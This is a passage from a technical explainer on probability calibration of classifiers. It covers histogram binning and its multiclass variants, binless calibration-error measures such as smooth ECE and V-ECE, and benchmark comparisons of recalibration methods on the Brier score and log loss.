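Arad and Rosset tested whether it helps to account during fitting for the later division of the class probabilities by their sum. They ranked eight options, including no recalibration, on seven text and image datasets. Isotonic regression fitted to each class and then divided came last or nearly last on log loss for six of the seven, with average ranks between 7.0 and 8.0. A single pooled isotonic function, divided after fitting, had average ranks between 2.0 and 5.2. When they fitted the pooled function to minimise the log loss of the divided probabilities, its rank improved on every dataset, to between 1.0 and 3.2. These results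 suggest that developers can have probabilities that sum to 1 without much loss of performance if the fitting accounts for the division.

### Which versions keep the predicted class

Confidence binning and top-label binning change only the probability attached to the predicted class, not the class itself, so accuracy stays the same. If binning lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the remaining 0.4 belongs to the other classes, but neither method specifies how much each one gets.

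Class-wise binning can change the prediction because each class has its own map. Scores of 0.50 and 0.45 may become 0.40 and 0.48, which gives the second class the higher score. Division doesn't affect this because it preserves the order of the classes. In Patel and colleagues' tests, applying BBQ to each class reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 53.9 percent. But a changed prediction is not always a mistake, and applying Platt scaling to each class raised accuracy from 80.33 to 80.48 percent.

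With pooled bins, all classes share one map. If the map never falls as the score rises, it can create ties but can't reverse the order of two classes, so breaking ties with the original scores restores the original prediction. On ImageNet, this restored pooled I-Max to the original accuracy of 80.33 percent, with the ECE still at 0.020. It also restored the accuracy of pooled equal-mass binning, but the probabilities were useless because the stated confidence was 1.5 percent when the classifier was right 80 percent of the time. Pooled equal-width binning recovered only to 80.21 percent because some of its narrow bins held so few cases that their frequencies were out of order.

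*h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists Gupta and Ramdas's reductions among the methods that often lower accuracy. That criticism applies to the class-wise version but not to the confidence and top-label versions.

Unrepresentative calibration data can make the loss of accuracy worse. Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025), in *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration*, applied the 2002 method to data spread over 100 devices, ten of which took part in each round. When the devices held very different mixes of classes and took part in few rounds, accuracy rose on the participating devices' own data but fell considerably on the full test set. They reduced the problem by changing how the central server weights the binned corrections.

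### Binning the whole vector

None of these versions is designed for full calibration, which concerns all K scores together. For full calibration, a developer can divide the set of possible score vectors into cells and replace each vector with the observed class frequencies in its cell. These frequencies sum to 1 without normalization, but accuracy can change because every case in a cell gets the same prediction.

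Gupta and Ramdas describe three ways to make the cells:

- Sierpinski binning makes one cell for each class whose score is above 0.5 and one for all remaining vectors. It can then split each class's cell again in the same way. With three classes, two rounds give 13 cells.
- Grid binning cuts every score at regular intervals, such as fifths.
- Projection binning takes the cases with the highest scores for class 1 as the first cell, then those with the highest scores for class 2 among the rest, and so on in rotation. Every cell gets about the same number of calibration cases.

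All three methods improved the calibration of a logistic regression on a three-class version of the forest-cover data. Gupta and Ramdas expect them to work reasonably well only up to about five classes. With ten classes, the "remaining" cell in Sierpinski binning covers 98 percent of the volume of possible vectors, and a fine grid again has far more cells than cases.

### How many cases full calibration needs

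A better choice of cells can't remove this difficulty. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) proved in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that the number of cases needed even to distinguish a perfectly calibrated classifier from one that is far from it grows exponentially with the number of classes.

They propose a weaker condition, projected smooth calibration. Unlike class-wise calibration, it covers the total score of every set of classes, such as the probability that an image shows an animal. It weights the errors by amounts that change only gradually with the scores. Sharp thresholds would make the computation as hard as a learning problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution.

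Checking the condition to within an error α takes on the order of K^(c/α) cases and steps, for some constant c. This is polynomial in K for a fixed α, but still enormous. If c were 1, ten classes and an error of 0.1 would require about ten billion cases. Gopalan and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, no method can be polynomial in both K and 1/α.

Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓ_p Error*, keep the cells but change how the gaps add up. For each cell v and class k, they multiply the gap by the share of cases in the cell, P(v), and combine the results as

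error = (Σ_v Σ_k (P(v) · gap_vk)^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ECE of the full vector, and as p grows it approaches the largest weighted gap. For every p above 1, they give an algorithm that reduces the error to ε with a polynomial number of cases. The number of classes enters only through a logarithm. Without constants and logarithms, the requirements are:

| p | Cases needed | With ε = 0.1 |
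|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1/ε² | 100 |
| 2 | 4/ε⁴ | 40,000 |
| 1.5 | 16/ε⁶ | 16 million |
| 1.1 | about 10⁶/ε²² | about 10²⁸ |

The algorithm is a form of histogram binning. It ignores cells with very few cases and looks for a cell with a large weighted gap for some class. It replaces that class's value with the observed frequency, then moves the vector to the nearest one that sums to 1. If two cells now have nearly the same vector, it merges them. It repeats these steps until no large gap is left. The squared error of the predictions rises by at most a small amount.

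Larger values of p need fewer cases because a cell with a share of at most ε can't have a weighted gap above ε, so the algorithm can skip such cells. But errors spread over many small cells hardly count when p is large, so a guarantee with p = 2 or above can hold for a badly calibrated classifier. Suppose a classifier's predictions fall evenly into 10,000 cells, and in every cell two classes are off by 0.5. The error is 1 for p = 1, about 0.007 for p = 2 and 0.00005 for p = ∞.

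## Can calibration error be measured without bins?

Much of the trouble with ECE comes from choosing the bins, so researchers have proposed measures that don't use bins. Some estimate the same average gap between confidence and accuracy in another way. Others measure a different quantity, because the calibration error itself can change abruptly when a classifier's scores hardly change.

### A jump that finer bins can't cure

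Suppose half the cases in a population have label 0 and half have label 1. A classifier that gives every case a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If the scores change to 0.499 for every case with label 0 and 0.501 for every case with label 1, each score differs from its case's label by 0.499, so the calibration error is 0.499. With a shift of ε instead of 0.001, the error is 0.5 − ε. It therefore approaches 0.5 as the shift shrinks, but is zero when there is no shift.

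This example comes from *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), who also point out its effect on binned estimates. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5, which separates the two scores and gives an ECE of 0.499. With fifteen bins, both scores fall in the middle bin and the ECE is 0. As bins are added one at a time, the estimate alternates between these values until the bins are narrower than 0.002. With a smaller shift, the alternation would continue to even narrower bins.

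The calibration error of 0.499 is right in one sense, because the shifted scores separate the classes perfectly and a map that sends 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1 would lower the Brier score from 0.249 to zero. But it is far too high as a measure of how misleading the scores are, because nobody who uses them unchanged would make worse decisions than with 0.5 for everyone.

Such jumps may be rare in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) works out exactly when they occur and compares binned ECE with a version that removes them by adding random noise to the logits. On image classifiers for CIFAR and ImageNet, the two values were nearly equal. The example is a good reason to look for a better definition, but not to discard the ECEs reported in earlier papers.

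### The distance to the nearest calibrated classifier

Błasiok and colleagues define the distance from calibration as the smallest average change in the scores that would make the classifier calibrated:

distance(f) = the minimum of average |f(x) − g(x)|, over all calibrated classifiers g

Dividing the cases into groups in any way and giving each group its event frequency produces a calibrated classifier. The example has only two kinds of case, so there are two calibrated classifiers. One gives every case 0.5, at a distance of 0.001 from the shifted scores, and the other gives each case its true label, at a distance of 0.499. The distance from calibration is the smaller of these, 0.001.

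The ordinary calibration error is the distance to the calibrated classifier that replaces each score with the frequency of the outcome among cases with that score. It is never less than the distance from calibration, which is the distance to the nearest calibrated classifier. A low calibration error therefore guarantees that the scores are close to calibrated ones, but they can also be close when the error is high.

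The distance is hard to compute, since ten kinds of case already allow 115,975 groupings. It also depends on which cases got which scores, and a list of scores and labels doesn't contain that information. Here are two populations with the same classifier:

| Kind of case | Share | Score | Frequency, population 1 | Frequency, population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
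| C | 40% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | 10% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

In both populations, the event happens in 40 percent of the cases with a score of 0.6 and in 60 percent of those with 0.4. In population 1, swapping the scores of A and D makes the classifier calibrated. This changes a fifth of the scores by 0.2, so the distance is at most 0.04. In population 2, the nearest calibrated classifier gives everyone 0.5, at a distance of 0.1. No test set of scores and labels can tell the two apart. (The paper's formula gives 0.02 for population 1, apparently because it counts only one of the two groups that change.)

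Błasiok and colleagues prove that the ambiguity can't be much worse than this. Scores and labels determine a lower and an upper limit for the distance, and the upper limit is at most four times the square root of the lower one. They call a measure consistent if powers of the distance bound it from above and below. ECE with unlimited data fails the upper bound because it can be large when the distance is small. Binned ECE can also fail the lower bound, since errors cancel inside bins and can make it small when the distance is large.

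Estimating the upper limit itself is not practical either. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) cites a proof that even telling a large upper limit from a much smaller one can take a number of test cases proportional to the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is far too many to collect when the inputs are images.

### Measures that follow the distance

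The simplest consistent measure is a modified ECE. For any set of bins, the distance from calibration is at most

binned error + average bin width

The proof uses histogram binning. Replacing every score with the event frequency in its bin gives a calibrated classifier. Each score moves by at most the width of its bin, which bounds its distance from the bin's mean score, plus the gap between that mean and the event frequency. Błasiok and colleagues define the interval calibration error as the smallest value of this sum over all possible sets of bins.

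They also advise anyone who uses ordinary bins to add the bin width to the binned error and to shift all the bin edges together by a random amount. With fifteen bins, a random edge falls between 0.499 and 0.501 only 3 percent of the time, so the average binned error in the example is about 0.015 and changes gradually as the predictions shift. But adding the width makes the estimate very conservative. A classifier with a binned error of 0.02 in fifteen bins is guaranteed only to be within 0.087 of a calibrated one, and a finite test set adds noise.

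A second measure, the smooth calibration error, weights each case's error y − s by a function of its score and takes the largest average that any allowed weighting can produce:

largest value of the average of w(s) · (y − s)

The weights lie between −1 and 1, and the weights at two scores may differ by no more than the scores do. Without the second restriction, the best weighting would be +1 wherever the scores are too low and −1 wherever they are too high, which would give the ordinary calibration error. In the example, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002, which limits the result to about 0.0005. The smooth calibration error is always between half and twice the lower limit of the distance.

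Smooth calibration error is also easier to estimate than binned calibration error. Futami and Nitanda (2025) report in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error and its relationship with functional gradient* that its estimation error on n test cases shrinks like 1/√n, while the guarantee for ECE with the best number of bins shrinks like 1/n^(1/3). They also quote a result that if a recalibration map may only shift scores by an amount that changes gradually, the most it can lower the Brier score is between the square of the smooth calibration error and twice that error. For the scores of 0.499 and 0.501, such a map lowers the Brier score by about 0.001, while an unrestricted map lowers it by 0.249. Smooth measures therefore don't capture improvements that need a very steep map.

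Kernel calibration errors compare pairs of cases. For two classes, a common version is

√( (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j (y_i − s_i) · (y_j − s_j) · e^(−|s_i − s_j|) )

A pair of predictions raises the total if both scores are too low or both too high, and lowers it if they are wrong in opposite directions. A function called the kernel gives the most weight to pairs with similar scores. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the Laplace kernel, used here, gives a consistent measure and that the common Gaussian kernel does not.

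In 2019, Widmann and colleagues proposed a multi-class kernel calibration error for whole score vectors. Because kernel errors compare pairs of cases, their value is no longer an average gap between score and frequency. Suppose half the cases have a score of 0.2 and a frequency of 0.3, and the other half have a score of 0.8. Whether the frequency at 0.8 is 0.9 or 0.7, the average gap is 0.1, but for a large test set the two-class formula gives 0.088 with 0.9 and 0.047 with 0.7.

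### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, suggest that binned ECE has stayed popular partly because people can read it off a reliability diagram. Their measure, smooth ECE, is consistent and comes with a diagram of its own. The computation has four steps:

1. Place each case's error, y − s, at the position of its score on the line from 0 to 1.
2. Spread each error out over nearby positions with a bell curve of width σ, reflecting whatever passes 0 or 1 back inside.
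3. Average the spread-out errors at each position, so that nearby errors in opposite directions cancel.
4. Take the absolute value at each position and add up over the line.

A wider curve allows more cancellation, so the measured error never rises as the width σ grows. Smooth ECE uses the width at which the error equals σ. It finds this width by repeatedly halving the search range, so the user doesn't have to choose one.

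Two inequalities explain this rule. The lower limit of the distance from calibration is at most the result plus σ, and the result is at most (1 + 1/σ) times this lower limit. When the result and σ are equal, the lower limit is therefore at most twice the smooth ECE, and the smooth ECE is at most the square root of twice the lower limit. The rule also avoids a curve so narrow that the jumps return or so wide that it hides real errors.

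For the scores of 0.499 and 0.501, the measures give these values with unlimited data:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.499 |
| ECE, 10 equal-width bins | 0.499 |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 0 |
| Distance from calibration | 0.001 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.0005 |
| Kernel calibration error (Laplace) | 0.016 |
| Smooth ECE | 0.020 |

The last three shrink to zero as the shift does, though the kernel error and smooth ECE do so slowly. The shift must fall to about a quarter of its size to halve either of them.

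The diagram replaces the points of a reliability diagram with a smooth curve, whose thickness shows how many cases have scores in each region. In Błasiok and Nakkiran's illustration, a classifier with an ECE of 0.161 in fifteen bins has a smooth ECE of 0.138 ± 0.016. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that the diagram leaves out sharpness, the detail that the probabilities retain. This makes it hard to compare histogram binning with isotonic regression, because both curves can lie close to the diagonal even if one method destroys more detail than the other.

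Lane lists a different measure, also called "smooth ECE", that smooths the labels instead of the errors and uses a fixed width of 0.01. The smooth calibration error in the previous section differs from both.

### Isotonic fits, local averages and running totals

In 2021, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed drawing the reliability diagram by fitting isotonic regression to the test set, and using the resulting fall in the Brier score as the calibration error. This measure has both weaknesses of isotonic regression, which assumes a monotone relationship and tends to overfit. If the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 from the earlier example belong to scores of 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52, the fit lowers the Brier score from 0.245 to 0.125. The apparent squared error is then 0.12, even though four fair coin flips could have produced these labels. A larger test set reduces the overfitting but doesn't remove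 it.

To measure full calibration, Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko proposed in 2022 to estimate the class frequencies at each score vector from the labels of other cases, giving more weight to cases with similar vectors. The calibration error is the average distance between each vector and its estimated frequencies. As the amount of data grows, this estimate converges to the true error of the full vector, which is not guaranteed with any fixed set of bins. But the user has to choose how quickly the weights fall as vectors become less similar, and with many classes few vectors are close to each other. Noise in the estimated frequencies also counts as miscalibration, as it does with bins.

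In 2022, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues measured calibration error without estimating frequencies. Their cumulative method sorts the cases by score and keeps a running total of y − s, divided by the number of cases. On a graph of this total, a steady climb means the scores in that range are too low, and a steady fall means they are too high. One version of the measure is the total's largest distance from zero.

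The running total requires no bins or widths and is much less noisy than ECE. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with 10,000 test cases and scores near 0.5, the total's largest distance from zero averages about 0.006, while ECE with fifteen equal-mass bins averages about 0.015. But errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the lower half of the scores are 0.1 too low and the upper half 0.1 too high, the total climbs to 0.05 and returns to zero. If the errors instead alternate in direction across ten equal stretches of scores, the total stays within 0.01 of zero. Błasiok and colleagues also list the measure as discontinuous, and in the example with 0.499 and 0.501 it jumps to 0.25.

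### V-ECE: the loss that recalibration would remove

The newest approach still estimates the average gap, but in a different way. Like Ferrer and Ramos's proposal, it defines calibration error as the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove. With the Brier score, this reduction in loss equals the average squared gap. Estimating it requires fitting a good recalibration map, which is an ordinary prediction problem that needs no bins.

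No single proper score gives the absolute gap in this way. With a smooth score such as the Brier score, a small gap d costs an amount proportional to d². A cost proportional to d itself requires a loss with a sharp corner exactly at the classifier's score, and one loss can't have a corner at every possible score. Berta and colleagues therefore use a different proper loss for each score, with the corner in the right place. For two classes, their estimator V-ECE comes down to

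average of (y − s) · sign(q − s)

where q is the recalibrated probability and the sign is +1 if q is above s, −1 if it is below and 0 if they are equal. The recalibration map only has to find the direction in which each score is wrong.

The 100 cases from the first ECE calculation show this. Their three groups have mean scores of 0.05, 0.65 and 0.95 and frequencies of 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00. If every case has its group's mean score and the map moves the groups up, down and up, V-ECE is

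0.4 · 0.10 + 0.2 · 0.15 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 0.09

which is the same as the ECE. It stays 0.09 if the map overshoots and moves 0.05 to 0.40 instead of 0.15. The squared error is less forgiving. The overshoot makes the Brier score in that group worse, so the group contributes −0.0525 per case instead of 0.01.

Berta and colleagues fit the map on four fifths of the test set, evaluate it on the remaining fifth, and repeat this for each fifth. Because the held-out labels don't influence the map's directions, each case adds the true gap on average if the direction is right and subtracts it if the direction is wrong. The expected result can therefore never exceed the true calibration error, although a single estimate can through sampling noise. Fitting and evaluating the map on the same labels would bring back the upward bias, because the map's directions would tend to match the chance deviations in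 those labels.

If the map gives the wrong direction for a case, the gap is subtracted instead of added, which lowers that case's contribution by twice the gap. For example, if the true gap is 0.02 and the map gives the wrong direction for a fifth of the cases, the average contribution is 0.012. The direction is hardest to find where the gap is small, but a mistake there has little effect.

Any estimator of calibration error from a finite sample is biased in some cases. Suppose a classifier gives every case 0.5 and the event has true frequency θ, so that the calibration error is |θ − 0.5|. The expected value of any estimator based on n labels is a polynomial in θ. But |θ − 0.5| is not a polynomial, because its graph has a corner, so no estimator can be right on average for every θ. V-ECE is designed to err on the low side. Its raw value can be negative, and Berta and colleagues then report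 zero, which slightly weakens the guarantee.

The recalibration map can be fitted with any method. The default fits temperature scaling first, then corrects it with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The same fit can split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which add up to the total.

### Testing the estimators against a known error

The true calibration error is unknown on real data, so Berta and colleagues built test problems in which they knew it. They took the predictions of eight kinds of model on 22 two-class and 21 multi-class datasets from the CalArena benchmark. For each model, they fitted TabICLv2, a pretrained predictor for tabular data, to learn how often each class occurred at each score. They treated these frequencies as the truth and drew new labels from them, three times for each model. They gave the estimators only the scores and the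 new labels.

The comparison had 17 estimators for two classes and 5 for more. For the absolute error with two classes, V-ECE with Beta calibration, a scaling method with three parameters, was slightly but significantly more accurate than the default V-ECE. The default was statistically tied with ordinary ECE in fifteen equal-mass bins, and also with two simpler versions of V-ECE. It beat the other estimators, including ECE with equal-width bins. The table shows the median ratio of the estimate to the true error:

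| Estimator (two classes, absolute error) | Estimate ÷ true error |
|---|---|
| V-ECE, default | 0.84 |
| V-ECE with equal-mass binning as the map | 0.48 |
| ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 |
| Similarity-weighted averages (Popordanoska) | 2.20 |

Equal-mass ECE and the default V-ECE were wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions. The second row shows how much the recalibration map matters when the classifiers are already good, with a median true error of only 0.012. A test set of 3,000 cases puts 200 in each of fifteen bins, where a frequency near one half has a standard error of about 0.035, so the direction of the correction is often little better than a guess.

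Smooth ECE does poorly in the benchmark, which scores it as an estimate of the average gap, but its inventors designed it to track the distance from calibration.

Berta and colleagues write that V-ECE was significantly more accurate than the debiased ECE for squared gaps. But in their detailed table the two are statistically tied, and the debiased ECE has the slightly lower normalised error, 0.09 against 0.11. The text and tables differ on several other figures too, so small differences between the leading estimators are weak evidence that one is better. The debiased ECE takes a fraction of a millisecond per 1,000 cases, and the default V-ECE about 1.6 seconds.

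The advantage of V-ECE is much clearer with more than two classes, where it was significantly more accurate than the other four estimators on all three versions of the full calibration error. Three of those four were also forms of V-ECE, with weaker maps. The fourth, the similarity-weighted average, was too high in nearly every trial and typically gave more than twice the true absolute error. V-ECE recovered a median of about 70 percent of the absolute error but only about 30 percent of the squared error, as expected if finding the direction of a correction is easier than finding its size. A low multi-class V-ECE is therefore weak evidence of full calibration, though a clearly positive one is good evidence against it.

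An accurate estimate isn't always the best one for comparing models. If an estimator is too high by about the same amount for every model, the order doesn't change. When Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models on each two-class dataset by absolute error, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.73 for smooth ECE, 0.72 for an estimate from isotonic regression and 0.62 for V-ECE. The detailed table has higher values for all three and puts equal-width ECE level with the best of them. Kängsepp and colleagues had also found that isotonic regression on the test set ranked models best among their estimators. In Berta and colleagues' results for more than two classes, V-ECE ranked the models best, with a correlation of 0.82 for the absolute error.

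The benchmark's "true" frequencies come from a fitted model, and errors in that fit may make them more irregular and harder to recover than real ones. All the datasets are tabular, so the results may not apply to image or language models. Many of the two-class models were also already nearly calibrated, and every estimator does worst on such models.

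## Does binning improve predictions in practice?

Histogram binning usually lowers a classifier's ECE, but in the largest comparisons it often doesn't improve the Brier score or log loss, and with hundreds of classes it can make them far worse. Scaling methods usually do better on these scores. Most studies where binning does better either focus mainly on calibration or extend binning to many classes in a different way.

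### The first wide test on neural networks

In 2017, Guo and colleagues were the first to test histogram binning and BBQ on a wide range of neural networks. They ran 19 tests, each on one trained network and one dataset. Fifteen tests used images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, house numbers from Google Street View, 200 species of birds and 196 kinds of cars. The other four used text: two collections of news articles, and movie reviews labelled by sentiment, once with two classes and once with five. When a dataset had more than two classes, they applied binning to each class separately and divided the results by their sum.

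These are six of the 19 tests, with all values in percent. Error is the share of wrong predictions, which temperature scaling can't change.

| Test | ECE before | ECE, histogram binning | ECE, BBQ | ECE, temperature scaling | Error before | Error, histogram binning | Error, BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, 2 classes | 6.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
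| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.5 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 27.8 | 34.8 | 28.6 |
| Cars | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 16.2 | 19.3 |
| Birds | 9.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 22.5 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 22.3 | 48.1 | 47.6 |

Histogram binning lowered the ECE in 17 of the 19 tests, and BBQ and temperature scaling each lowered it in 18. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in ten of the fifteen image tests. Histogram binning had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on the cars, the house numbers and one CIFAR-10 network in Guo and colleagues' table, although they write that temperature scaling outperformed every other method on images. On text, histogram binning and temperature scaling each had the lower ECE in two tests.

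Histogram binning also had a lower ECE than BBQ in 13 of the 19 tests, whereas Naeini and colleagues had found the reverse on two-class data. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that simple corrections work best. Some of the differences are tiny, though. On CIFAR-10, most recalibrated ECEs are below 1 percent, so noise in the test set could easily change how the methods rank.

Histogram binning raised the log loss in 13 tests and BBQ raised it in 14, while temperature scaling lowered it in all 19. On ImageNet with ResNet-152, the log loss was 0.90 before recalibration, 1.45 after histogram binning and 0.87 after temperature scaling. The results for the binning methods clearly don't fit Guo and colleagues' remark that log loss roughly follows the trends of ECE.

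The two-class movie review test is the only one in which binning didn't have to combine probabilities corrected separately for each class. Log loss on that test fell from 0.337 to 0.284 with histogram binning, 0.278 with BBQ and 0.274 with temperature scaling. One test with 1,821 sentences is not much evidence, but it suggests that much of the damage in the other tests came from extending binning to many classes.

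### Are modern networks still overconfident?

The 2017 paper is better known for its claim that modern networks are overconfident and that larger ones tend to be more overconfident. Its explanation is that a large network eventually classifies nearly all its training images correctly, and can then lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while the log loss on the test set rose.

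Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 image models from 16 families and found no general trend for newer or more accurate networks to be badly calibrated. Two recent designs that don't use convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate models and the best calibrated, before and after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE but made fewer mistakes.

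The choice of bins affects this kind of comparison too. Minderer and colleagues found that, for one family of ResNets, the number of bins determined whether more accurate models had a higher or lower ECE. The cause is noise, which adds more to ECE when the model is less accurate and when the bins are smaller.

They also examined how much such differences matter by comparing two of their models, one with a classification error 0.08 lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. In a simulated task where the system could decline to answer for a fixed penalty, the more accurate model had a lower overall penalty at every rate of declining up to 70 percent.

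More recent networks are often underconfident. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) reported this for many of the best image models, including Vision Transformers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the same for three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2 percent and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8 percent and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced these ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. The method can correct underconfidence as well as overconfidence, because a temperature below 1 raises confidence and one above 1 lowers it.

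Recalibration can make calibration worse when the images change. Blur and other corruptions reduce a network's accuracy faster than its confidence, so an underconfident network at first becomes better calibrated. But if recalibration has already raised its confidence to match its accuracy on clean images, the same corruptions make it overconfident. With the most severe corruptions, EVA's ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without recalibration. Hekler and colleagues tested three other methods, including a form of isotonic regression, and all of them worsened calibration at the two highest levels of corruption.

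The 2017 finding is best read as a description of the networks of its time. Miscalibration is still common, but its direction and size vary by model, so developers have to measure them for each one.

### Judging recalibration by the Brier score

The largest comparison of recalibration methods so far is CalArena, which Berta and colleagues released in May 2026. They describe it as nearly 2,000 experiments, though their table lists 1,791. Each experiment fits a recalibration method to one model's predictions on a calibration set, then uses it to correct that model's predictions on a test set. Of these experiments, 41 use images and the rest use tabular data, such as customer or patient records.

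CalArena's main measure is post-hoc improvement:

improvement = Brier score before recalibration − Brier score after it

The improvement is the Brier score before recalibration minus the Brier score after it, both computed on the same test cases. A positive value means the predictions got better. Recalibration never lowers refinement error, so any fall in the expected Brier score must come from lower calibration error. If the recalibration map merges scores with different outcome rates, refinement error rises, which reduces the measured improvement.

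In the earlier example with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, replacing each score with its true frequency gives an improvement of 0.025, while replacing both with the base rate gives −0.065. Yet both corrections bring the ECE to zero, including the second, which removes all the information in the scores.

This problem also occurs with real data. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 classifiers on two-class tabular tasks. Of these, a baseline that ignores its input and always predicts the class frequencies ranked first on a calibration measure related to ECE.

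Berta and colleagues also report each method's win rate, which is the share of the other methods it beats on an experiment, averaged over all the experiments. They include the unrecalibrated model in the comparison, which makes it easy to see which methods are worse than no recalibration.

### Results with two classes

CalArena has three two-class benchmarks: 832 experiments with classical models such as random forests and boosted trees, 314 with newer tabular models, and 13 with image networks. The table shows the average improvement, multiplied by 100. ECE here uses 15 bins.

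| Method | Brier, classical tabular | ECE, classical tabular | Brier, newer tabular | Brier, images | ECE, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 3.21 | 2.85 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 3.17 | 3.25 |
| Platt scaling (logits) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.39 | 2.77 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 2.81 | 2.24 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 1.81 | 0.15 | 3.02 | 2.87 |
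| BBQ | 0.10 | 2.42 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 3.95 |
| Histogram binning, equal-width | 0.08 | 2.13 | −0.02 | 0.36 | 3.42 |
| Scaling-binning | −0.32 | 2.26 | −0.25 | 2.84 | 3.14 |
| Histogram binning, equal-mass | −0.44 | 2.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 | 2.44 |

On the classical tabular tasks, the four binning methods ranked in the top four of twenty competitors on ECE. But on the Brier score, equal-mass histogram binning came last and scaling-binning second to last. Berta and colleagues report that the binning methods were worse than no recalibration by win rate.

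BBQ and equal-width binning have slightly positive average improvements. A method can improve the average while making most models slightly worse if it helps a few badly calibrated models a lot. Even quadratic scaling's average improvement of 0.36 has a 95 percent interval of ±0.39, so the averages alone don't establish that any method helps on these tasks. Many of the models were already well calibrated, and no method had a win rate much above 0.6.

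Equal-mass bins probably did so badly because in many tabular tasks one class is rare. Suppose the event happens in 2 percent of cases and a classifier identifies them perfectly, for a Brier score of zero. With ten equal-mass bins, the top bin holds a tenth of the cases, so the event's frequency there is 0.2, and the Brier score rises to 0.1 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.016. Equal-width bins would separate the two groups and keep the score at zero. Scaling-binning also uses equal-mass bins, which would explain its low ranking.

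Binning did better on the image tasks, where the networks started out less well calibrated. Equal-mass binning and scaling-binning came close to temperature scaling on these tasks. BBQ had the largest fall in ECE but one of the smallest gains in Brier score. Temperature scaling gained 2.81 without changing the refinement error, so BBQ's smaller gain was probably due mostly to an increase in refinement error. The order of the methods on images is uncertain, though, because there were only 13 experiments on a handful of datasets.

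The binning methods differ more in log loss. On the classical tabular tasks, equal-mass histogram binning raised it by 0.125 on average, and equal-width binning by 0.104, while BBQ lowered it by 0.004. A bin without a single positive case predicts a probability of exactly zero, which leads to a very large log loss if a positive case later falls in that bin. The imaginary cases in BBQ's prior keep its predictions above zero, so on log loss the 2015 method is a real improvement over the 2001 one.

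### Results with more classes

For more than two classes, CalArena applies binning to each class and divides the results by their sum, as Guo and colleagues did. The table again shows average improvements multiplied by 100, so accuracy is in percentage points. The image column covers 20 experiments on six datasets, and ImageNet is reported separately.

| Method | Brier, classical tabular | Brier, images | Brier, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet |
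|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 5.17 | – | – | – |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.52 | 4.80 | 0.33 | 3.21 | 0.00 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.42 | 4.06 | 0.42 | 3.84 | 0.00 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | 4.09 | 0.32 | 3.20 | 0.00 |
| BBQ | 0.00 | 0.89 | – | – | – |
| Histogram binning, equal-width | −0.13 | 0.29 | −11.04 | −2.90 | −6.02 |
| Histogram binning, equal-mass | −4.39 | −5.10 | −65.06 | 2.84 | −73.73 |

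On ImageNet, equal-mass binning lowered the ECE by 0.028, nearly as much as temperature scaling did, but accuracy fell by 74 percentage points. The ECE does not reflect this loss. This result confirms, on eight networks, an earlier finding by Patel and colleagues.

### Which methods lead

The two-class leaders, averaged over the three benchmarks, are quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the logits and Beta calibration. All three pass a simple function of the score through a sigmoid. Quadratic scaling adds a squared term to Platt scaling:

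q = σ(c·z² + a·z + b)

Beta calibration treats scores near 0 and scores near 1 differently:

q = σ(a·log(s) − b·log(1 − s) + c)

With a = b, this is Platt scaling. In fourth place is a spline, a smooth curve with a penalty on bending.

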